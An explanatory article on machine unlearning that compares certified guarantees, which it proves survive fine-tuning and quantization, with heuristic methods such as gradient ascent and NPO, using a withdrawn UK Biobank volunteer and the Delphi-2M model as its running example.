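# Provable and heuristic machine unlearning: which survives later changes to a model, and at what cost

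## What does it mean for a trained model to forget data?

Machine unlearning is the removal of chosen training data's effect from a machine-learning model that has already learned from it. The model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts until the model's predictions fit the examples. An example is easy to delete from storage afterwards, but it is hard to get the weights to where they would have been without it. The obvious method is to retrain from the start without the example, which can take about as much computation as the original training. Researchers have looked for methods that need less computation since at least 2015. Some of these methods come with a mathematical proof about the result, while others, including most of those used on large language models (the systems behind chatbots), rely on tests.

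UK Biobank, a research collection of genetic and medical records from half a million volunteers, routinely passes deletion requests on to scientists. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) reproduces an email in which it told a research group that some participants had withdrawn and no longer wanted their data used. Volunteers can withdraw in three ways. Under the most complete, "No further use", UK Biobank destroys all the information and samples the person gave. According to UK Biobank's *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP*, researchers on its online platform then lose access to the population-level files that contained the volunteer's data until they accept an update. The process takes a day or two, and enforcement was due to begin in April 2026.

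That deals with the record, but suppose the volunteer's medical history was also one of the 402,799 used to train Delphi-2M. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes this model, which predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's earlier diagnoses. It has the same basic design as a language model but is small, with 2.2 million weights. Training took 200,000 steps. At each step, the program calculated how the prediction error on a batch of 128 histories would change with each weight, then adjusted the weights slightly to reduce that error. Each history was used about 64 times on average.

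The finished model does not store those 64 small movements separately, so there is no entry to erase. They changed the same 2.2 million numbers as everyone else's, and each later step started from weights that the earlier steps had moved, so the volunteer's diagnoses also altered what the model learned from other people. The *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) concludes that deleting a person's training data leaves the model's parameters (another word for its weights) unchanged unless someone retrains the model.

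Institutions have not settled what to do about this remainder. UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* treats trained weights as the researcher's property and asks for a copy, which other researchers can then obtain. It contains no rule for volunteers who withdraw after training. Our Future Health, another British health programme, warns volunteers in *How can I leave the programme?* that even a full withdrawal cannot remove their data from research already done.

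### Who wants deletion

The best-known motive for unlearning is data-protection law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people withdraw consent to the use of their data in certain circumstances, though Ginart and colleagues cite legal scholars who doubted that artificial intelligence could ever meet the aims of the "right to be forgotten". Italy's data-protection authority nevertheless fined OpenAI 15 million euros in 2024, but a court later overturned the decision (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*).

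Copyright is a second source of demand for unlearning. Several newspapers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles. A rights holder may object to what a model learned from their work as well as to copied passages. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, imagine a model trained on unauthorized worked solutions to mathematics problems. Blocking its answers to those problems would not remove any general skill it had learned from the solutions.

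Sometimes a model needs to forget data because the data are bad. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) describes attackers who add doctored samples to a malware detector's training data so that it catches less malware. It also describes a colleague who lent a laptop to a friend, then kept seeing news about the quiz show "Jeopardy!" on their phone even after deleting the friend's search. The operator of a malware detector can reasonably stop worrying once it catches malware again, but a volunteer who has left a medical study has no similar check, because they are worried about anything that anyone might one day extract from the model's weights.

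Cao and Yang's paper also named the task. They rewrote a learning algorithm so that it depended on the training data only through a small number of sums. Forgetting an example then meant subtracting its terms from the sums and recomputing the model. For Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, this took less than a second, while retraining took more than a day. Applying the method to a model like Delphi-2M would take a lot of computation, because an example's contribution at each training step depends on the weights that all the earlier steps produced.

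Ginart and colleagues were the first to define what deletion should achieve when training involves chance. They also developed two deletion methods for k-means, an algorithm that sorts data into k groups around k centres. On average across six datasets, the methods handled deletions more than 100 times faster than rerunning standard k-means. A year later, *Approximate Data Deletion from Machine Learning Models* (2020) loosened the goal from reproducing the retrained model to approximating it, on the grounds that full retraining is infeasible when requests need a prompt answer.

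### The retrained reference

The definition uses three terms. The **forget set** is the exact training examples whose effect someone wants to remove, in this case one volunteer's history. The **retain set** is all the other training data, here the remaining 402,798 histories. The **retrained reference** is the model produced by running a stated training procedure on the retain set alone. For Delphi-2M, that procedure would include the 200,000 steps, the batches of 128 and every other setting. There is no such exact set of examples in a request to make a model forget a topic or a dangerous skill, and researchers dispute whether "unlearning" is the right word for it.

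Retraining does not have a single possible result, however, because the same procedure gives a different model each time. Training starts from randomly chosen weights (initialization) and then takes the examples in a random order. Delphi-2M's procedure also inserts "no event" markers at random points in each history. Reusing the same random numbers would not solve this, because removing one history would generally change which examples are batched together.

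The effect of chance on an overall score can be small. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five training runs of a 300-million-weight language model for each source of randomness. The standard deviation of the loss, a measure of prediction error, was about 0.008 when both the initialization and the data order varied, and nearly as large when only one of them did. Either source alone is therefore enough to change the result of training.

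Models with similar scores can still behave differently, though. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, all on the same text. Accuracy was mostly consistent from run to run, but individual answers to multiple-choice questions were less so. Agreement between runs settled at about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. These models had at most 410 million weights, but *Physics of Language Models* (2025) also found large swings in benchmark accuracy at 1.3 billion weights, even with the data order fixed.

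Any single retrained model is a poor stand-in for the reference, because two retrained models can look interchangeable when training ends but perform very differently after further training. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small models on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, varying only the initialization and the data order. The models finished within 5% of one another in loss. Yang and Park then trained each model further on a new task, computing angles between lines that join cities, and tested it on combinations of cities from regions that had not appeared together in the new examples. Accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. The setting is artificial, and the size of the gap may not carry over to commercial models.

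For this reason, "as if never trained on it" has to compare two probability distributions over models. Suppose a model has only one weight. Training with the volunteer's history gives values that scatter around 3.00, and training without it gives values that scatter around 3.01, but in both cases single runs land anywhere between 2 and 4. Nobody can tell from a final weight of 2.7 whether the history was used. We can ask how often a procedure produces each possible result, and whether retraining without the history would produce it equally often. The retrained reference is therefore a distribution over possible models, and a claim to have unlearned something is a claim about the procedure that produced the weights.

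### Exact, certified and heuristic unlearning

**Exact unlearning** means that the unlearned model has the same probability distribution as the retrained reference. Ginart and colleagues point out that retraining from scratch with fresh random choices trivially satisfies this, so the aim is to achieve it with less computation. Xu and colleagues require the distributions to be equal, "not agreement on a finite prompt set", since a model could answer ten thousand test questions correctly and still reveal the influence of the deleted data on the next. The standard concerns only the deleted data. Ginart and colleagues observe that even a program that prints its entire dataset could support exact deletion, provided the deleted record no longer appears in the printout. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls exact unlearning computationally infeasible for large language models.

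**Certified unlearning** allows the unlearned model to differ from a reference model that never used the forget set, but proves that their distributions lie within stated bounds of each other. Epsilon limits the factor by which the probability of any outcome can differ between the two, and delta allows a small additional difference in probability. If epsilon is 0.1, an outcome with a 1% chance under the reference has at most about a 1.1% chance after unlearning, plus delta. An outcome can be anything observable about the model, including whether an attempt to extract the volunteer's diagnoses succeeds. The guarantee weakens as epsilon and delta grow, and large values can make it nearly meaningless. Exact and certified unlearning together make up **provable unlearning**.

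**Heuristic unlearning** covers every method judged by testing the resulting model, without a proof that relates it to the retrained reference. Gradient ascent, the simplest, reverses the usual training step to raise the model's error on the forget set. Negative preference optimization (NPO) trains the model to disfavour the forget-set answers, but limits how strongly it pushes against them. How well such methods do depends on what the tests measure. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) scored eleven of them on forgetting, preserved ability, whether an outsider could detect the deletion, and whether the provider could show evidence of it. No method passed on all four counts. NPO failed only on preserved ability, while gradient ascent failed on everything except detection by outsiders, where it earned a partial mark. Tiwary and colleagues used a retrained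 model only as a benchmark for the scores, since they consider retraining impractical as a remedy.

### What happens after release

Whichever kind of claim a provider makes, it describes the model at release, and models usually change afterwards. **Post-processing** is anything that anyone does to the released model without using the forget set again. Fine-tuning continues the training on other data, such as a customer's own documents. Quantization rounds each weight to a coarse grid so that it takes fewer bits to store, which can help a developer run the model on a phone. A language model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Distillation trains a second model to imitate the outputs of the first. Even querying the model counts, because its answers are new outputs computed from the weights.

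All of this could happen to Delphi-2M. Diagnostics World News (2025) reported that researchers can obtain its weights through UK Biobank's access procedure, so a hospital could in principle fine-tune the model on its own patients. If the hospital's files included the withdrawn volunteer's history, fine-tuning on them would be a new use of the forget set and no longer post-processing. Some data services rule out most of these possibilities. For example, UK LLC, which hosts data from British population studies, does not currently let researchers take AI models out of its secure environment.

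Shmatko and colleagues have already done something close to distillation. They used Delphi-2M to generate 400,000 artificial medical histories and trained a second model only on those. The second model's average score for ranking who will develop a disease was 0.74, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, which is 0.03 below the original's. The artificial histories resembled those in the training data no more closely than they resembled histories the original model had never seen, which is some evidence against outright copying. Still, nearly everything the second model can do comes from the volunteers' records, even though it was never trained on them directly. If a volunteer withdraws now, the second model's training files contain no record of theirs to delete.

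A guarantee is **closed under post-processing** if it still holds, with the same numbers, after any change of this sort. Yoon and colleagues point to experiments in which a little fine-tuning, or quantization alone, revealed content that a model had supposedly forgotten. Evaluating an unlearning method therefore means checking which of its claims about forgetting remain true after someone changes the model, and comparing the resources needed for a lasting claim with those needed for retraining.

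## Why does a retraining guarantee survive later changes to the model?

A certified guarantee survives later changes to the model because it covers every possible result of the unlearning procedure, and post-processing can only regroup those results. The proof takes a few lines and shows why several other ways of being "close to the retrained model" can fail when someone rounds the weights or trains them a little further.

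### The definition

Let U stand for the model that the unlearning procedure produces, and R for a reference model that never used the forget set. Both are random. The procedure achieves (ε, δ) certified unlearning if two inequalities hold for every set S of possible models:

Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R ∈ S] + δ

Pr[R ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U ∈ S] + δ

"Pr" means "the probability that" and "∈" means "is in". The Greek letters are epsilon (ε) and delta (δ), and e is a constant, about 2.718. In the first line, the probability that the unlearned model is in S is at most e^ε times the probability that the reference model is in S, plus δ. The second line swaps the two models. The multiplier e^ε is about 1.11 when ε is 0.1, 2.72 when ε is 1, and 148 when ε is 5.

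S can be any set of models. For Delphi-2M, the disease-prediction model, it might be every setting of the 2.2 million weights that gives the withdrawn volunteer's real diagnosis a probability above 90%. The definition uses sets because the chance of getting any one exact setting of the weights is practically zero, with or without the volunteer's data.

The second line rules out forgetting too much. Suppose 20% of retrained models answer some question about the volunteer correctly because the answer is easy to guess, while the unlearned model never does. The first line can still hold if epsilon is 0.5. The second fails because 20% is more than delta. It should fail, since never answering correctly when retrained models sometimes do is also evidence of the deletion.

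These inequalities come from differential privacy, a property of training that limits how much any one record can change the distribution of the result. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that certified unlearning uses the inequalities without requiring the original training to have been private. If epsilon and delta are both zero, the two probabilities must be equal for every S, which is exact unlearning.

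### Two choices of reference

The definition doesn't specify where R comes from. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) requires only that some algorithm exists that takes the retain set alone and whose output satisfies both inequalities, and the provider never has to run that algorithm.

The simplest definition compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition. Another common definition also runs the unlearning procedure on the retrained model, with nothing to forget. Koloskova's group mostly uses this version, as do Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*. Both groups' methods add random noise to the weights, which ordinary training does not, so an observer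 might recognise the unlearned model by its noise even if no trace of the forget set remained. Putting both models through the same noisy procedure removes that clue.

Neither kind of reference has used the volunteer's history, so the volunteer can accept either. The choice matters more to the model's users, because noise can make both sides of the second comparison equally useless. The certificate in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) guarantees that the two sides are indistinguishable, but not that they are useful.

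### The proof

Start with a change that involves no chance, such as rounding every weight to a fixed grid. Call it f, so that f(U) is the rounded unlearned model and f(R) is the rounded reference. Choose any set S of rounded models. Now go back and collect all the unrounded models that f sends into S, and call this collection T. (Mathematicians call T the preimage of S.) The rounded model is in S exactly when the unrounded one was in T, so

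Pr[f(U) ∈ S] = Pr[U ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R ∈ T] + δ = e^ε × Pr[f(R) ∈ S] + δ.

The middle step applies the definition to T, which is valid because the definition holds for every set of models. Swapping U and R in the same argument gives the other inequality. Epsilon and delta do not change.

Fine-tuning involves chance, since it usually takes the examples in a random order. If all the random numbers are drawn in advance, fine-tuning becomes a fixed map, like rounding, and the inequality holds for every possible draw. Averaging over the draws, each weighted by its probability, gives the inequality for fine-tuning as a whole. Delta stays the same because it is the same for every draw.

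The proof places few restrictions on f. It can take any amount of computation, and it need not be known when the provider issues the certificate, so it can be an attack that someone invents in twenty years. It can also depend on the model. If a hospital inspects Delphi-2M's weights, decides from what it finds to fine-tune on cardiology patients, then quantizes the result and distils it into a smaller model, the whole sequence counts as a single f. Epsilon is no larger for a thousand steps than for one. However, f must work without the forget set, because otherwise the reference on the right-hand side would also have used the volunteer's data.

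For exact unlearning the proof is shorter still. If U and R have the same distribution, then so do f(U) and f(R).

Many proofs in this area measure the gap between the two distributions with a single number, called a divergence. The corresponding fact for divergences is the data-processing inequality, D(f(U), f(R)) ≤ D(U, R), which means that processing can shrink the divergence but never increase it. Su (2024), in *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy*, treats this property as an axiom that any definition of privacy must satisfy. The Rényi divergence, which Koloskova and colleagues use in their proofs, has the property. It takes the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each outcome, raises it to a power α, averages the result over the reference's outcomes, takes the logarithm, and divides by α − 1. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) gives the standard conversion, in which a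 Rényi divergence of at most r at order α implies certified unlearning with ε = r + log(1/δ)/(α − 1), for any δ between 0 and 1.

### A near miss

It is tempting to read delta differently, as the probability that the factor e^ε fails to hold. On that reading, outcomes that are much likelier under U than under R may occur, as long as they occur with a total probability of at most delta. The two readings look almost the same, but only the original one is closed under post-processing. Take a multiplier of 2 (epsilon about 0.69), a delta of 1%, and a procedure with three possible results:

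| Result | Unlearned model | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0% |
| B | 40% | 20% |
| C | 59% | 80% |

Result A fully reveals the deletion but has only a 1% chance of occurring. B and C stay within a factor of 2, so the procedure passes on both readings. Now suppose that rounding turns A and B into the same model, which has a 41% chance under unlearning and a 20% chance under the reference, a ratio of 2.05. The factor of 2 now fails 41% of the time instead of 1%, so the tempting reading no longer holds. The actual definition still holds, because the most it allows is 2 × 20% + 1%, which is exactly 41%.

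Räisä, Koskela and Honkela (2025), in *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity*, found this weakness in a published family of privacy definitions built on the looser reading. In their view, a guarantee "was not real in the first place" if an attacker can weaken it just by processing the output.

### What a detector can find

The two inequalities have an equivalent form that is easier to picture. Suppose the volunteer's lawyer builds a detector. It examines a model and raises an alarm if the model appears to have learned from the volunteer's history and then unlearned it. Let S be the set of models that set off the alarm. The detector's false-alarm rate is the chance that R is in S, and its catch rate is the chance that U is. The first inequality then becomes

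catch rate ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate + δ.

With epsilon at 1 and delta at 0.00001, a detector with 1% false alarms catches at most 2.718 × 0.01 + 0.00001, or about 2.7%, of unlearned models. If the lawyer tolerates 50% false alarms, the first inequality gives a limit of 136%, which has no effect because it is above 100%. The second inequality limits the detector to 81.6%, compared with 50% for pure guessing. The table gives the lower of the two limits for several values of epsilon, with the same delta.

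| Epsilon | Highest catch rate at 1% false alarms | Highest catch rate at 50% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 54.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 69.7% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 81.6% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 97.5% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.7% |

A certificate with an epsilon of 5 therefore rules out very little, at least on its own.

The limits on the two error rates apply to any detector, including one that first fine-tunes the model, quantizes it and queries it many times, because these steps are all ways of examining the original model. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, proved that limits of this kind are equivalent to the (ε, δ) inequalities.

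Closure under post-processing can also help disprove an unlearning claim. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) train and unlearn many models, then ask an auditor to guess from the finished model which batches of data it learned and then unlearned. The auditor's guess is post-processing, so the certificate limits how often the guess can be right. If the auditor does reliably better than that limit, the claimed epsilon is false. Their analysis also covers two models that started with different forget sets. Each is within epsilon of the same reference, so when delta is zero they are within twice epsilon of each other. An observer would therefore struggle to tell which forget set a model had unlearned.

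### The same treatment on both sides

The proof applies f to both sides of the inequality, so the guarantee after fine-tuning compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has had the same fine-tuning. It does not prevent the model's knowledge from changing after release.

Say a hospital fine-tunes the unlearned Delphi-2M on its own patients, and the model then gives the volunteer's heart disease a probability of 80%. This would not by itself break the guarantee, because a model that never used the volunteer's history could learn the patterns that heart disease follows from the hospital's patients. If 30% of retrained models would reach 80% after the same fine-tuning, then an epsilon of 0.1 allows the unlearned model to do so with a probability of up to about 33%. The guarantee is that the model will reveal little more about the volunteer than the retrained model would have revealed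 after the same changes.

Triantafillou and colleagues make the same point about the model at release. A retrained model may answer some forget-set examples correctly because it generalizes from the rest of the data, and then the unlearned model should answer them correctly too. Unlearning has to remove the additional knowledge that came from training on those examples. A standard measure of this for a single example is its memorization score, which is the chance that a model gets the example right after training on the full dataset, minus the chance that it gets it right when that example is left out. An ordinary photograph of a cat would usually score near zero. If the training data labels the photograph "chair", the score may be close to one, since few models would predict that label without training on that example.

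### The mean of 1,000 numbers

We can check all of this by hand on a very small "model", the published mean of 1,000 survey responses, each a number between 0 and 1. If one respondent withdraws, deleting their number moves the mean by at most 0.001, as when that number is 1 and all the others are 0.

The survey could simply recompute the mean, of course. Suppose instead that it keeps the old mean and adds noise, which is closer to what a provider can afford to do with a neural network. The reference is the mean of the remaining 999 numbers with the same kind of noise added, so this is the second choice of reference from above. Zhang and colleagues use a standard formula for the amount of noise:

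σ ≥ (Δ/ε) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, Δ is the most the value can change, and ln is the natural logarithm. With Δ at 0.001, epsilon at 0.5 and delta at 0.00001, σ is about 0.0097, roughly ten times the largest change the noise has to hide. Zhang and colleagues also mention a tighter calculation, which lowers σ to about 0.0070 for the same guarantee.

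Using Rényi divergence gives the same result. At order 48, the divergence between two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.0097 and centres 0.001 apart is about 0.255. Converting this to epsilon adds log(100,000)/47, or about 0.245, for a total of 0.50.

Suppose the 1,000 numbers add up to 500.2, so their mean is 0.5002. If the respondent who withdraws had contributed 0.9, the other 999 numbers add up to 499.3 and have a mean of 0.4998.

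Without noise, the two means differ by only 0.0004, but anyone who checks whether the published figure is above 0.5 can tell them apart with certainty. Rounding to the nearest whole number, a crude form of quantization, widens the gap to 1 because it turns 0.5002 into 1 and 0.4998 into 0. In terms of the definition, S is the set of figures above 0.5, and U is in it with probability 1 and R with probability 0. Any multiple of zero is zero, so delta would have to be 1 whatever the value of epsilon.

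With noise added, the old mean is above 0.5 about 50.8% of the time and the correct mean about 49.2%. Rounding to a whole number therefore gives 1 with almost the same probability in both cases, so whoever rounds the published figure learns almost nothing about the withdrawal. No other calculation on that figure can reveal more than epsilon and delta allow.

The survey must, however, draw the noise only once. If it published 10,000 versions of the old mean, each with fresh noise, a reader could average them. The noise in the average would have a standard deviation of about 0.0001, so the gap of 0.0004 would be visible. Copying one published figure 10,000 times reveals nothing more about the deleted number, because copying is post-processing, whereas each fresh version uses that number again. In general, k separate releases with the same epsilon and delta can add up to k times epsilon and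 k times delta, though Kairouz and colleagues give a tighter bound. A language model that has been through certified unlearning once can answer a billion questions without weakening its guarantee, but a provider who keeps unlearning from the original weights and releasing the results has to count every release.

### Closeness that does not last

Researchers also measure the distance to a retrained model without using probabilities over all sets. Su shows why later processing may increase such a distance. If a definition compares the distributions of two outputs and no post-processing can increase the difference it measures, then it can depend only on how well the best detectors trade false alarms against missed detections. The proof uses David Blackwell's 1950 theorem that if one pair of distributions is at least as easy to tell apart as another at every false-alarm rate, then some randomized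 processing turns the first pair into the second.

**Distance between weights** fails this requirement, as the example of the two noiseless means showed. *Unrolling SGD* (2021) describes the usual version, which it calls verification error, as the straight-line distance between the weights of a retrained model and those of an unlearned one. A distance between whole distributions also fails if it depends on how far apart the values lie. Su's example is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Multiplying every output by ten is a permissible f, and it makes the Wasserstein distance ten times as large.

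Neither a large nor a small weight distance shows whether unlearning worked. *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (2026) notes that reordering a network's hidden units, the intermediate values it computes, leaves its predictions unchanged but can move its weights very far from where they were.

Certified unlearning covers a model's behaviour as well as its weights. Behaviour is a function of the weights, so by the closure proof, if the distributions over weights for unlearned and retrained models satisfy the (ε, δ) inequalities, the distributions over their answers do too. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) objects to the retraining standard as a whole, arguing that a tiny shift in a network's weights can change its behaviour enormously, so approximate indistinguishability from a retrained model cannot be expected to produce approximately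 the same behaviour. The premise is correct and is a good reason to distrust verification error, but the conclusion does not follow for certified unlearning, because the guarantee compares distributions. It does not ensure that a particular unlearned model matches a particular retrained one, since even two retrained models can differ in their answers.

**Equal accuracy on the forget set** does not guarantee equal accuracy after later changes, because accuracy measures only which answer a model picks, not how probable the model considers it. Suppose a question in the forget set has two possible answers. A retrained model gives the right answer a probability of 10%, while a model in which a heuristic method has merely suppressed the answer gives it 49%. Both pick the wrong answer, so both score zero. If a later change to the weights raises the right answer's probability by two percentage points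 in each model, the retrained model is still wrong at 12%, but the suppressed one is right at 51%.

Aiming for the lowest possible score is no better. Yoon and colleagues observe that a model can reduce its overlap with the correct answers to zero by refusing every question, while a retrained model would still get some of them partly right. The lower score counts as better on the test, even though it takes the model further from the retrained reference.

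**Average distance between predictions** is a more careful measure. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses a definition of this kind, counting unlearning as successful if the predictions of the unlearned and retrained models differ by at most a small amount on average over a test set. But an average can hide a single bad case. Suppose the two models give the same predictions on 9,999 prompts, and on one more the unlearned model outputs the volunteer's diagnosis. The average difference is at most 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1, but anyone who types that prompt can get the diagnosis.

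Two models that agree on every possible input can still behave differently after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning acts on their weights, which may differ. For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and multiplies its input by a × b. One copy has a = 0 and b = 5, and the other has a = 0 and b = 0, so both output 0 for every input. Each copy then gets one ordinary training step on a single example, with input 1 and correct answer 1. The step changes each weight in proportion to the model's error and to the other weight. In the first copy, the 5 had no effect on the output before training, but it now lets the model learn. With a step size of 0.04, a moves from 0 to 0.04 × 5 = 0.2 while b stays at 5, so a × b becomes 1, the correct answer. In the second copy, both weights are 0, so neither changes at this step or any later one.

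A provider could certify the model's answers instead of its weights, by proving the (ε, δ) inequalities for everything a user can obtain by querying the model. That guarantee would still hold whatever people did with the answers, including training another model on them. It would not cover someone who obtained the weights and fine-tuned them.

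## What do gradient ascent and preference-based unlearning change?

Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO) lower the probability that a model assigns to the forget-set text. Both start from the trained weights and take further training steps, usually until some test score looks acceptable. Neither requires working out what a model retrained without the forget set would do. This saves compute, but it also means that neither method optimizes for matching that model.

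### Gradient ascent

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives the answer y to the prompt x, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Ordinary training lowers the loss −log π(y | x). This loss is zero when the model is certain of the answer and grows without limit as the answer becomes less likely. The gradient, written ∇, lists how steeply a quantity changes with each weight. An ordinary training step moves the weights θ a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, and gradient ascent moves them the opposite way:

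θ ← θ − η × (average of ∇log π(y | x) over the forget set).

Here η is the step size. Treating log π(y | x) itself as the loss and minimizing it gives the same update.

Gradient ascent only loosely undoes training by raising the loss that training lowered on these examples. Training used each example at many different settings of the weights, while gradient ascent starts from the final setting and computes gradients from there, so its steps do not retrace the original ones.

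The size of gradient ascent's steps is also a problem, because they are largest for answers that the model has already unlearned. Suppose a model chooses between two answers using a single score z, and gives the right one a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^−z). The slope of log p with respect to z is 1 − p, which is 0.01 when the model is 99% sure of the right answer and 0.99 when its confidence has dropped to 1%. The updates also never stop, because log p has no lower limit.

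Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. They studied it on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A model can know these authors only from fine-tuning, so producing a retrained model takes little compute: the fine-tuning is repeated without the authors to be forgotten. Zhang's group tested statistically whether the unlearned and retrained models scored alike on forget-set questions, and counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. When two authors were to be forgotten, gradient ascent came closest to the retrained model at its sixth step. After that, the model became much less like the retrained one, and its general ability dropped sharply. The best step at which to stop varied from case to case without a clear pattern.

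### Adding the retain set

Many practical versions minimize a sum:

(average of log π(y | x) over the forget set) + λ × R(θ).

R measures damage outside the forget set, and λ sets its weight. In gradient difference, R is the ordinary loss on retained examples, so each step pushes the loss up on the forget set and down on the retain set. In another variant, R is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current and original models' answers to retain-set prompts, which is zero when both models give every answer the same probability. The KL penalty keeps the model close to the original, which had learned from the forget set.

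These terms usually help, but ascent on the forget set and descent on the retain set can work against each other when the two sets are similar. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Ascent Fails to Forget*. A small classifier trains on 14 points on a line: five negative points at −1, four positive at 1, one negative at 3 and four positive at 4. Its best solution misclassifies only the point at 3. Someone then asks for two of the points at 4 to be deleted. Retraining would keep the same solution, which gets 11 of the remaining 12 points right. But ascent on the two deleted points exactly cancels descent on the two identical points that remain, so the model trains as if there were no data at 4. The best solution then gets both remaining points at 4 wrong and the other ten points right. Further training on the retain set may not repair the damage, because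 the model can be stuck in a local minimum, where every small change increases the loss.

Gradient ascent raises the loss on retained examples that are similar to the deleted one, even if they are not exact duplicates. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) analyses gradient ascent on one deleted point in linear regression and finds that the extra loss on a retained point grows with the square of its overlap with the deleted point, so twice the overlap means about four times the extra loss.

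### NPO

NPO adapts a method called direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one dispreferred. Zhang and colleagues dropped the preferred answers and put the forget-set answers in the dispreferred role. Let r be the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the original model. The NPO loss is the forget-set average of

(2/β) × log(1 + r^β),

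where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. This loss cannot go below zero, whereas the loss in gradient ascent can fall forever.

The original model stays fixed, so log r changes with the weights exactly as log π(y | x) does. Differentiating the loss with respect to log r gives 2r^β/(1 + r^β), and the chain rule then gives the gradient:

∇(NPO loss) = W × ∇log π(y | x), with W = 2r^β/(1 + r^β).

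This is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by a weight, W. At the start, r is 1, so W is 1 and the two methods take the same step. As the answer becomes less likely, W shrinks towards zero. If β is 0.1 and the answer is 100 times less likely than at the start, r^β is 0.01^0.1, or about 0.63, so W is 1.26/1.63, or about 0.77.

That is still more than three quarters of the full push. The next table extends the calculation, with β still at 0.1. The values in its last column hold if each step of plain gradient ascent lowers log π(y | x) by the same small amount.

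| How many times less likely the answer has become | Weight W | Steps NPO needs to get there, relative to gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.77 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.57 | 1.3 |
| 10^10 | 0.18 | 2.5 |
| 10^20 | 0.02 | 11 |

The large numbers are realistic for long answers. If each token in a 50-token answer becomes 2.5 times less likely, the whole answer becomes about 10^20 times less likely, and NPO has almost stopped lowering its probability. The same change per token makes a five-token answer only about 100 times less likely.

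Zhang and colleagues studied logistic regression, a simple classifier, in the case where the forget-set examples overlap very little. They proved that the model's distance from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under negative preference optimization (NPO). As NPO's parameter β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

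NPO changes the model more slowly than gradient ascent does, so a developer has much more time to stop. On TOFU, NPO with a retain loss was the only method Zhang and colleagues compared that achieved meaningful forgetting of 20 authors while largely preserving the model's abilities. With more weight on the retain loss, it also passed their test when forgetting 90% of the authors.

A single utility score can still miss considerable damage. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) used NPO with a retain loss to remove ten of the TOFU authors. Overall utility fell from 0.62 to 0.57, but for the retained authors, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.98 to 0.47. A retrained model scored 0.97 on the same measure.

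### SimNPO

Fan and colleagues trace part of NPO's trouble to its comparison with the original model. Every answer starts with a weight of about 1, whether the model had memorized it thoroughly or barely knew it, so early training is close to plain gradient ascent and can do its damage before the weight falls. Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the original model and divides by length. In its usual form, the loss is

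(2/β) × log(1 + q^β), with q = π(y | x)^(1/|y|),

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, so q is a kind of average probability per token. The gradient is again that of gradient ascent times a weight, now (1/|y|) × 2q^β/(1 + q^β). Answers that are already unlikely get a smaller push from the start, and a short answer gets a larger weight than a long one with the same q.

When removing the ten authors, SimNPO raised the p-value against the retrained model from NPO's 0.79 to 0.99, with utility about the same at 0.58. But *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) points out that, without NPO's comparison to the original model, SimNPO's forget loss has nothing to limit the model's drift from the original. It reports a large loss of utility even with a retain term.

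### No term for the retrained model

Xu and colleagues write most optimization-based methods as a weighted sum of a forget loss, a retain loss and an optional penalty for moving away from the original model. In gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, the forget loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the given answers. The other terms reward good performance or small changes elsewhere.

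Suppose a retrained Delphi-2M would give the withdrawn volunteer's heart disease a probability of 30%. Unlearning should then lower the original model's probability to about 30% and no further. If the retrained model would instead give 0.1%, unlearning should continue until the probability is about 0.1%. The objective is the same in both cases, so the developer cannot use it to decide when to stop.

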